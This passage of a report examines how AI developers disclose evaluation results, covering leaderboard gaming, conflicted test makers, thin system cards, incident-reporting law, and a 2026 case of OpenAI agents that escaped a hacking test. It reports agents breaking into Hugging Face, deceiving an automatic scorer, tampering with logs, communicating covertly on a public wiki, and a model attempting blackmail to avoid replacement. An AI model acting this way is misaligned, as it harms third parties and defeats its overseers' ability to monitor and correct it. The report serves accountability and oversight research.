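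*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that developers could enter several versions of a model privately and then publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and another 16 on a separate ranking for models that work with images.

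Publishing the best of several versions inflates a score just as publishing the best of several test runs does, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose that 27 versions each have a true score of 1,200, and that each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the middle, so

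expected best score = 1,200 + 2.0 × 10 = 1,220.

The developer can publish a score about 20 points too high without having improved its model. There is a 99% chance that at least one of the 27 scores is more than 10 points too high. The table gives the average overstatement for other numbers of versions and sizes of error.

| Equally good versions tested | Error of 5 points | Error of 10 points | Error of 20 points |
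|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 | 31 |
| 27 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 50 | 11 | 22 | 45 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a small model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, or a standard deviation of nearly 11 if these were the usual 95% margins. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

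LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer exploits this noise when it enters many versions and keeps the best score.

LMArena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena's operators reply in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. The operators' own simulation, based on real Arena data, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That matches an error of 5 points in the table, so much of the dispute is about how large the error is.

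The overstatement also shrinks after release, because the developer didn't use the new votes to choose which version to release. If a score is 20 points too high after 3,000 votes, the excess should fall to about 10 points after 6,000 votes and 2 points after 30,000. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. By then, though, journalists and customers may already have seen the launch-day ranking.

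The operators also rightly point out that versions usually differ in quality, and that a ranking that helps a developer find its best one is working as it should. This defence holds only if the public gets the version that earned the score. Meta's high-ranking entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, but Meta released a different version for download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests (quoted in Branford and Kraft, *The Benchmark Trap*, 2026).

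Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how much Meta gained from testing 27 versions, because the other versions' scores remain private. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's public replies did not address this. The public could also have used those scores to judge how reliably Meta produces good models.

Singh and colleagues also argue that the site favoured large companies. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. This data is useful for training. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena answers that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. It also says that any developer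 may test as many versions as the site has capacity for, and that large companies enter more models because they build more.

The paper discloses that most of its authors worked for Cohere, an AI developer whose own models competed on the site. LMArena, which was defending its own product, disputed many of the paper's figures in its reply, but not the count of 27 versions.

### Examiners with something to sell

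Developers often report results on tests that other people wrote, but those people may depend on the developer for money. In December 2024, OpenAI promoted o3 partly on its results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that the research organisation Epoch AI had commissioned from mathematicians. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Branford and Kraft report that the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until the o3 announcement, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems.

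OpenAI's promise matters because a model that has seen a problem in training may remember the solution. Branford and Kraft cite no evidence that OpenAI broke its word, and they overstate their case when they write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". A score can be accurate even if the developer paid for the test. But people who saw o3's score at the announcement didn't know about the funding, so they couldn't take it into account, and they had no written agreement to hold OpenAI to.

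Some companies both rank AI models and sell the data that developers use to train them. Scale AI, for example, runs the SEAL rankings and has listed OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it ranks, as customers. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that such a company has a reason to write tests that suit its customers. They also argue that its rankings could be biased even if everyone acts in good faith. If the people who write a customer's training data also judge the models, they may prefer the one that learned their idea of a good answer.

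Bansal and Maini simulated this with AI models in place of people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had almost the same score on Chatbot Arena, played the staff of two rival data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers used each set to train a separate copy of a smaller model. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies' answers to 805 new questions.

| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
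|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude | 39.1% | 60.9% |

Claude and GPT-4o each rated the copy it had trained more favourably, so the order of the two copies would depend on which company published the ranking. When Bansal and Maini converted the results to ratings like those on Chatbot Arena, the Claude-trained copy was 81 points ahead with Claude as judge and 7 points behind with GPT-4o.

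The experiment shows how the bias could arise, but not how large it is in practice. A single AI model has a more uniform style than a company's many human staff, so the simulation may exaggerate the effect. Bansal and Maini say they don't see the effect in the actual SEAL rankings. Maini also works for DatologyAI, which prepares training data, and so may have a stake in how people view Scale AI.

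### What system cards leave out

STREAM is a checklist of what a developer should report about its chemical and biological tests so that an outsider can judge them. Reed and colleagues applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually scored each test separately and then settled their differences in a meeting with the third author. They also sent their assessments to the companies, which could object.

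Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one test in at least one report. No report met the other seven. None gave a sample question with an answer, a full account of how the developer elicited the model's capabilities, or a statement of what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Individual tests met fewer criteria than the reports did together. OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19.

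Readers can't tell what some scores mean without a sample question. Anthropic's report gave Claude's results on 33 private questions about biological weapons, but a good score might mean that the model could recall textbook facts or that it could plan a difficult procedure. For the virology test, Google reported margins of error but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported expert scores but no margins of error.

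These reports were among the most detailed available, so other developers probably did worse. But the companies wrote them before STREAM existed, and McCaslin may have applied the checklist strictly, having helped to write it.

Reporting on social effects is thinner. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 183 later evaluations, mostly by outsiders. The scores covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more widely and more rigorously.

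The comparison of rigour is a little unfair to developers, because Reuel and colleagues kept mainly peer-reviewed papers from outside researchers but included blog posts and press releases from developers. The decline in developers' reporting doesn't depend on that comparison. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people who build models and learned that developers tend to neglect such disclosures unless they help sell the product or satisfy a regulator. Outsiders can't make up for all of this, because only the developer knows where its training data came from or what training cost.

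The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed some of the indicators and added new companies, so part of the fall may come from stricter indicators and a different mix of companies.

Model cards for models that anyone can download vary widely in how much safety information they contain. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had a card with safety-specific fields. The number of safety-related terms in a card depended largely on which company had made the model and had almost nothing to do with the model's popularity, so users evidently don't reward thorough safety documents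 with more downloads. Counting terms is a crude measure, however, since a card can mention a danger without describing how anyone tested for it. Many cards give only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content.

These studies measure how much developers disclose, not whether the disclosures are accurate. A developer could meet every STREAM criterion for the tests it reports and still leave out a test that went badly.

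### Unflattering results and outside tests

Developers do publish results that make their models look bad. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 described a fictional test scenario in which the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic published research showing that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. OpenAI also clearly explained in its o3 card that a change from multiple choice to open-ended questions had made one biology test harder.

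An unflattering admission, such as Anthropic's confirmation of the Cathedral break-in, is more believable than a reassuring one. But candour can also be good for business, since frank reports support Anthropic's image as the developer that takes safety most seriously. Published bad results also don't show how many others remain unpublished. The same report that described the blackmail included no sample questions from its bioweapons test.

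Outside tests help because the tester can test every model the same way. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI announced a public ranking of leading models' safeguards, which showed a hundredfold gap between them. Readers would struggle to find such a gap by comparing system cards, since each developer designs its own tests.

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 with 17 sets of tests and reports on 78 models. One set measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, cheat to complete ordinary work. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. Each model faced 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeated every variant five times.

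OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences mean little, but the gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is far too large to be chance. A model's developer isn't a reliable guide to how often it cheats, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs.

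Models rank differently on different tests. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Google and OpenAI could therefore each truthfully advertise a different Gray Swan result.

How Gray Swan counts failures also affects how safe a model looks. It reports that Astra's safeguards against requests for help with chemical weapons failed in 1.4% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. Faisal reports that Gray Swan found that the safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

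Gray Swan also has a stake in the results. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes a contest with $300,000 in prizes for ways to break through leading models' safeguards. The company sells what such contests produce. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers private tests before release, with findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Like other security vendors, Gray Swan gains from frightening results, but it could lose a contract if its results for a large customer are harsh. According to Faisal, the company pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

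A policy on payments doesn't fully solve the problem that Bansal and Maini raised about data companies. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. But it draws the attacks for its tests from its public contests, and it sells developers a continuous supply of attacks for safety training. A customer's model could do better on the public tracker because it was trained on similar attacks. Nothing in the published results shows that this has happened, but to rule it out, readers would need to know which developers bought the attacks and when.

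## What did the 2026 Hugging Face breach show about developers as witnesses?

A system card mostly covers tests that went as the developer planned. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack, so outsiders could compare OpenAI's account of the failure with Hugging Face's.

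### From 16 to 21 July

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to report the breach. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an attack by an AI agent that had reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had stopped the attack, analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and notified law enforcement, but it didn't know which model the agent ran on.

The main attack ran from 11 to 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI, still unaware that its models were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Staff traced this to the hacking test and then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, they learned that it had already replaced two of those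 credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

OpenAI learned of its own role partly from Hugging Face, the victim, as Willison pointed out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). It told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

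The evidence suggests that OpenAI failed to detect its models' role in the attack during those five days, rather than concealing it. If OpenAI had known, it would have had little reason to call the victim and ask about its own data. It went public within about a day of making the connection.

The first statement still made OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was. Just after describing how a model had broken into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Most readers would take this to mean that the team had detected the break-in. But OpenAI explained in a technical report in August that the alert was about later activity in its own systems. That activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and at first nobody saw a connection between the two. The July sentence was close to a half-truth, though it may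 only have been careless, and OpenAI had called its findings preliminary.

### How the account grew

OpenAI updated its statement on 28 July, gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published the 37-page technical report on 26 August.

| Date | Account | What it added | What OpenAI says it did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face's disclosure | An AI agent had broken in | That its own models were responsible, until 20 July |
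| 21 July | OpenAI's first statement | OpenAI's models did it during a test | The full extent of the activity, which it was still investigating |
| 28 July | Update to the statement | The agents had used four accounts on four other services, and a few more in other tests | Whether there were further cases, since its review was unfinished |
| 5 August | Conference talk | The problem began in May, and agents had breached OpenAI's own systems before the attack | That it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident, until they compared credentials |
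| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report | Staff had seen warning signs in May and June | How significant the agents' communication was, in the case of its security leaders in early July |

Each new account started at an earlier date. The July statements covered the attack and the escape that led to it. Fortune (2026) reported that speakers at Black Hat traced the origins to 7 May, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. A list of events at the end of the technical report begins on 20 April.

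Some of the statements were accurate but narrow. On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In August it added that a model from the same family as Astra, its next product, had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left behind. Both statements can be true, because this model was a separate version that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and it hadn't attacked Hugging Face. But a customer waiting for Astra would have wanted to know about the 19 July incident.

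OpenAI and outside reviewers also gave different reasons for the agents' attack. OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined the agents' records for 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI had chosen. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their finding that the agents had developed a way to cheat on every task within four hours. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the reviewers concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting their answers.

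An agent that breaks into a company to cover up its cheating is more worrying than one that goes looking for an answer. OpenAI's report mentioned attempts to deceive the scorer and tamper with logs, but treated them as a side issue. Its staff and the reviewers had many of the same records, so they differed in how they interpreted the evidence. A developer can influence that interpretation even when it hands over the data.

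Forlini also noticed that the technical report left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents and the examples of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat. Hugging Face's report on the attack was a few pages shorter but included lines of code and evidence from its systems.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem before July. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the hacking test, where agents were using the message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

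The agents then overloaded a shared service, which failed on 4 July. Investigators found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents got back onto the internet the next day.

In its report, OpenAI accepted that "some early signals" could have led to a faster response. It also wrote that, in early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents weren't aware that the message board existed or that the agents' communication was important. But the staff who dealt with the June alert had already identified the board. OpenAI's failure was therefore partly in detection and partly in passing on what its staff had found.

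Under the US rules for medical devices, the 30-day reporting deadline can start when any employee learns of a problem. A deadline counted from 26 May would have fallen on 25 June, more than two weeks before the main attack. The comparison is imperfect because the device rules cover products on the market and injuries to patients, whereas the model mainly responsible here was experimental and OpenAI never intended to sell it. Someone would also have had to judge in May that a repeat was likely to cause serious harm, although device makers have to make similar judgements about malfunctions.

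OpenAI's case is closer to that of the device maker Philips, which assessed complaints about its foam one at a time, than to that of Guidant, which knew about its defibrillator's defect and misled the FDA. No public evidence shows that OpenAI knew before 20 July that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

Hugging Face was also a better witness than most patients could be, because it had logs and a security team. But it wasn't neutral, since its disclosure advised companies to have a capable AI model ready that they can run on their own computers, and Hugging Face distributes such models.

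### The German wiki

On 4 September, a group of researchers called the Nightingale Collective published evidence that OpenAI agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki to exchange answers to a different test. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents began posting there on 24 May, and that a moderator noticed and started deleting their pages on 2 June. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst at the start of July.

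The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is strong. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by agents, and that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. Anyone can put a company's name in a username, but the researchers published their data for others to check, and OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it.

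It is less clear when OpenAI found out. The Nightingale researchers noted that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the wiki. They inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. That is plausible, but the test could also have ended for another reason.

Reuters had more direct evidence, though from anonymous sources. Two people familiar with the matter told it that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept it quiet. If so, OpenAI probably knew about the wiki before 26 August, when it published the technical report without mentioning it. Four people said that attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation, but didn't say when it had learned about the wiki.

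Willison doubted that OpenAI had tried to cover up the incident, because the evidence was on public websites. That argument has some force, but the edits had been public since May and outsiders hadn't connected them with OpenAI. A company could reasonably have expected them to stay unnoticed for longer.

After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan said OpenAI refused to answer. Both men want to investigate or regulate AI companies more closely, so they aren't neutral. Still, refusing to answer a specific question is more suspicious than not volunteering the information. The European Commission did receive a report from OpenAI about the wiki but wouldn't say when it arrived.

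OpenAI's main defence was to class the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system hadn't followed human intentions, and it said it had already disclosed similar cases. It added that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour, and promised to publish a reporting framework. Leaving the wiki out of a report on Hugging Face is defensible, because it belonged to a different test in which the agents already had permission to use the web. But as a result, readers of the August report didn't learn that other OpenAI agents had been secretly cooperating on a public website during the same weeks.

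If OpenAI's officials knew about the wiki in August, they may have left it out because it seemed to be a separate matter, because it was embarrassing, or for both reasons. Readers couldn't tell which from the finished report.

### Earlier activity on Hugging Face

A second dispute concerned Hugging Face itself. On 16 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over user accounts there and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May (carried by CNA as *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, 2026). Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had found signs that agents used two accounts to probe the site on 13 May.

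OpenAI's technical report had already described an agent that used someone's exposed credential on 13 May to look for a file on Hugging Face, and other agents that used six more credentials on 26 May. OpenAI said it had no evidence linking the 26 May activity to the July attack. In *OpenAI AI智能体5月就疑似“探测”Hugging Face*, a Chinese account of the Reuters story, 李 writes that the newly found probing seemed to go beyond what OpenAI had described. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had already disclosed the events of 13 May and had privately informed Hugging Face.

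This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the wiki. Two outside experts thought the probing fitted what was known about OpenAI's agents, but one of them, Sydney Von Arx, had helped write the wiki report. Nobody has shown that the probing led to a break-in at that stage. Wiedermann-Möller also favours a pause in AI development, which the findings could help to justify. OpenAI's reply, as reported, didn't deny the probing, so the disagreement is mostly about how much of an event a company has to describe before it can claim to have disclosed the event.

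Other discoveries suggest that OpenAI often didn't know what its agents had done, rather than knowing and concealing it. Outsiders found activity on 12 more websites, according to Fortune (2026). Two people told Reuters that OpenAI employees hadn't realised their agents might be behind malicious activity on RubyGems, a library of software packages, until the Nightingale researchers published their findings.

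### Tens of thousands of incidents

In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents". The number came from anonymous sources, who didn't break it down by company. It covers cases in which a model did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting round a safeguard or trying to avoid monitoring.

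This category is much broader than break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. It includes both failed and successful attempts, and events in internal tests and in the real world. Some of the incidents came from exercises similar to red-teaming, and most hadn't caused any known harm outside the companies.

The total number of test runs is also large and known only vaguely. According to Mills' sources, Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands or more. If the two companies had made a million runs between them, a 2% problem rate would produce 20,000 incidents. The same rate in 100,000 runs would produce 2,000 incidents, though the models would be no safer.

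Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. These runs used tasks that the model couldn't solve without escaping, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use and can't be used to estimate the number of escape attempts across all of Anthropic's test runs.

The count did show that the public knew about only a small part of what the companies were examining. That same month, OpenAI and outside researchers had disclosed that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe incident the company had seen and that its review was going more slowly than it had hoped.

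A narrower definition gives a far smaller number. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs for signs that models had reached the internet from closed environments. It found three incidents in which models had broken into other organisations, PBS reported, or about one per 47,000 runs. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with an outside company that set up the test environments. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations had noticed any of them before the search, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026).

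## What must AI developers report by law, and what escapes?

The longest-running legal duty to report AI failures applies to cars. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of vehicles that drive themselves or help a human drive. Laws on developers of general AI models are much newer. California's took effect in January 2026, and state officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below its reporting threshold.

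### Crash reports

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems do all the driving in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi. Level 2 driver assistance systems steer, brake and accelerate, but a human must keep paying attention. A company must report a serious crash on a public road if either kind of system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The duty therefore applies even if the software handed control back to the driver a moment before the collision.

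The company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed a tow. Less serious crashes involving these systems go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

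These triggers leave companies little room for judgement. If an air bag went off, the company must report the crash even if it thinks its software was blameless. The five days begin when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. A medical device maker, by contrast, first judges whether its device may have contributed to an injury.

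NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Before then, companies had one day to report deaths, hospital visits and collisions with vulnerable road users. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), this forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although the agency often didn't follow up for several days. The amendment also ended most duplicate reports, in which a vehicle's operator and the developer of its software each described the same crash. Companies with nothing to report no longer had to confirm this every month. NHTSA estimates that the annual paperwork fell from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

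Some of that paperwork was useful as a check. Two companies' accounts of one crash can contradict each other, although NHTSA says the duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion. The monthly confirmations forced a company hiding a crash to file a false statement. Now it can file nothing, which still breaks the rules but is harder to distinguish from a month without crashes.

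Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions its designers intended, and the written description of the crash. Tesla used this option for its robotaxis. In May 2026 the descriptions became public, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two of the crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. In one, the operator sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. Someone who had seen only the redacted report would probably have blamed the software, because the redaction hid the remote operator's role.

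### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

The omitted part revealed the most about Cruise's software. A human driver had caused the first impact, and even a good driver might not have avoided the second. But the car then moved off because its software had misidentified what it had hit.

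Cruise said it had shown regulators the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees who knew about the dragging had played the video in meetings without mentioning it, expecting regulators to notice it themselves. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. The firm blamed poor leadership and bad judgement more than a plan to deceive. Although Cruise was paying for the investigation, the findings reflected badly on the company.

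California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. The NHTSA settlement also required Cruise to report how many vehicles it ran and how far they drove, which the crash reporting order doesn't require. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The fines were small for a company of its size, and losing the permits did far more damage. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December.

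### Miles and human drivers

Even complete crash reports can't show whose cars are safest. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far these travel. Without those figures, a high crash count may only reflect a lot of driving.

Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about. A robotaxi records its surroundings and sends the data to its operator. Most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. A manufacturer that monitors its cars closely can therefore report more crashes than a rival whose cars crash more often.

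Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with an estimate for human drivers. Fortune (2026) reports that over 127 million miles its cars had 80% fewer crashes that caused injuries and 91% fewer that caused serious injuries. Outsiders can check many of the crashes against NHTSA's records, but they depend on Waymo for the mileage. Waymo's researchers also choose which roads and drivers to use for the human estimate, and how much to add for minor crashes that go unreported to police.

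These choices could change the size of the advantage, but Waymo's estimate of the injury crash rate among human drivers would have to be five times the true rate to account for all of an 80% reduction. Waymo's data is much weaker evidence about deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 127 million miles is too few for a reliable comparison.

Tesla also reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven on Autopilot, its driver assistance system. But human drivers were supervising the cars, and Tesla decided which crashes to count. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) alleged that Tesla's safety data had serious statistical problems.

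### What counts as an incident in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines four kinds of incident. Judging by public accounts, the Hugging Face breach clearly did not meet three of the definitions, and whether it met the fourth is arguable.

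| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury | No reported theft of weights or injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true, killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage | No reported harm near that scale |
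| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The agents had tried to deceive an automatic scorer and tamper with logs in a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not deception. Whether this showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of judgment, and the developer is the first to judge. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by Mission Local, reports the state's view that the breach didn't meet the threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a similar Politico report and adds that break-ins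 disclosed by Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either.

If a developer decides that an incident qualifies, it has 15 days from discovery to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be brief. Under the reporting rules posted on Counsel Stack, it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas a car company must update NHTSA on important changes.

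Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Their reports could matter a great deal, since outsiders found the agents on the German wiki. But Cal OES must review developers' reports, while it can choose whether to read the public's.

Nobody can obtain the reports through California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary, with incidents combined and developers' names removed. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Secrecy may encourage developers to report more frankly, but customers won't be able to tell which developers had incidents, and researchers will struggle to check whether a known event was counted.

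SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements, which can include half-truths, about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, face fines of up to $1 million per violation for false statements, unreported incidents or breaches of their own published safety frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check whether developers comply. The group wants stricter regulation, but the breach bore out its point that the state would depend on journalists, employees and officials' suspicions to detect violations.

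### Proposals to widen the definition

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links the request directly to the breach.

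The proposal's strength is that it would require developers to monitor their models as well as report incidents, which removes the incentive not to look that a duty to report can create on its own. It would also clarify whether the law covers models that are still being tested. The existing text doesn't clearly exclude them, and its report form includes a question about internal use, so the high thresholds for harm were probably the bigger obstacle in July.

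But OpenAI's definition fits the incident it had already disclosed. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face but probably not two other important warnings: the German wiki, which was open to anyone, and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems before the attack, because no other organisation's secrets were at stake.

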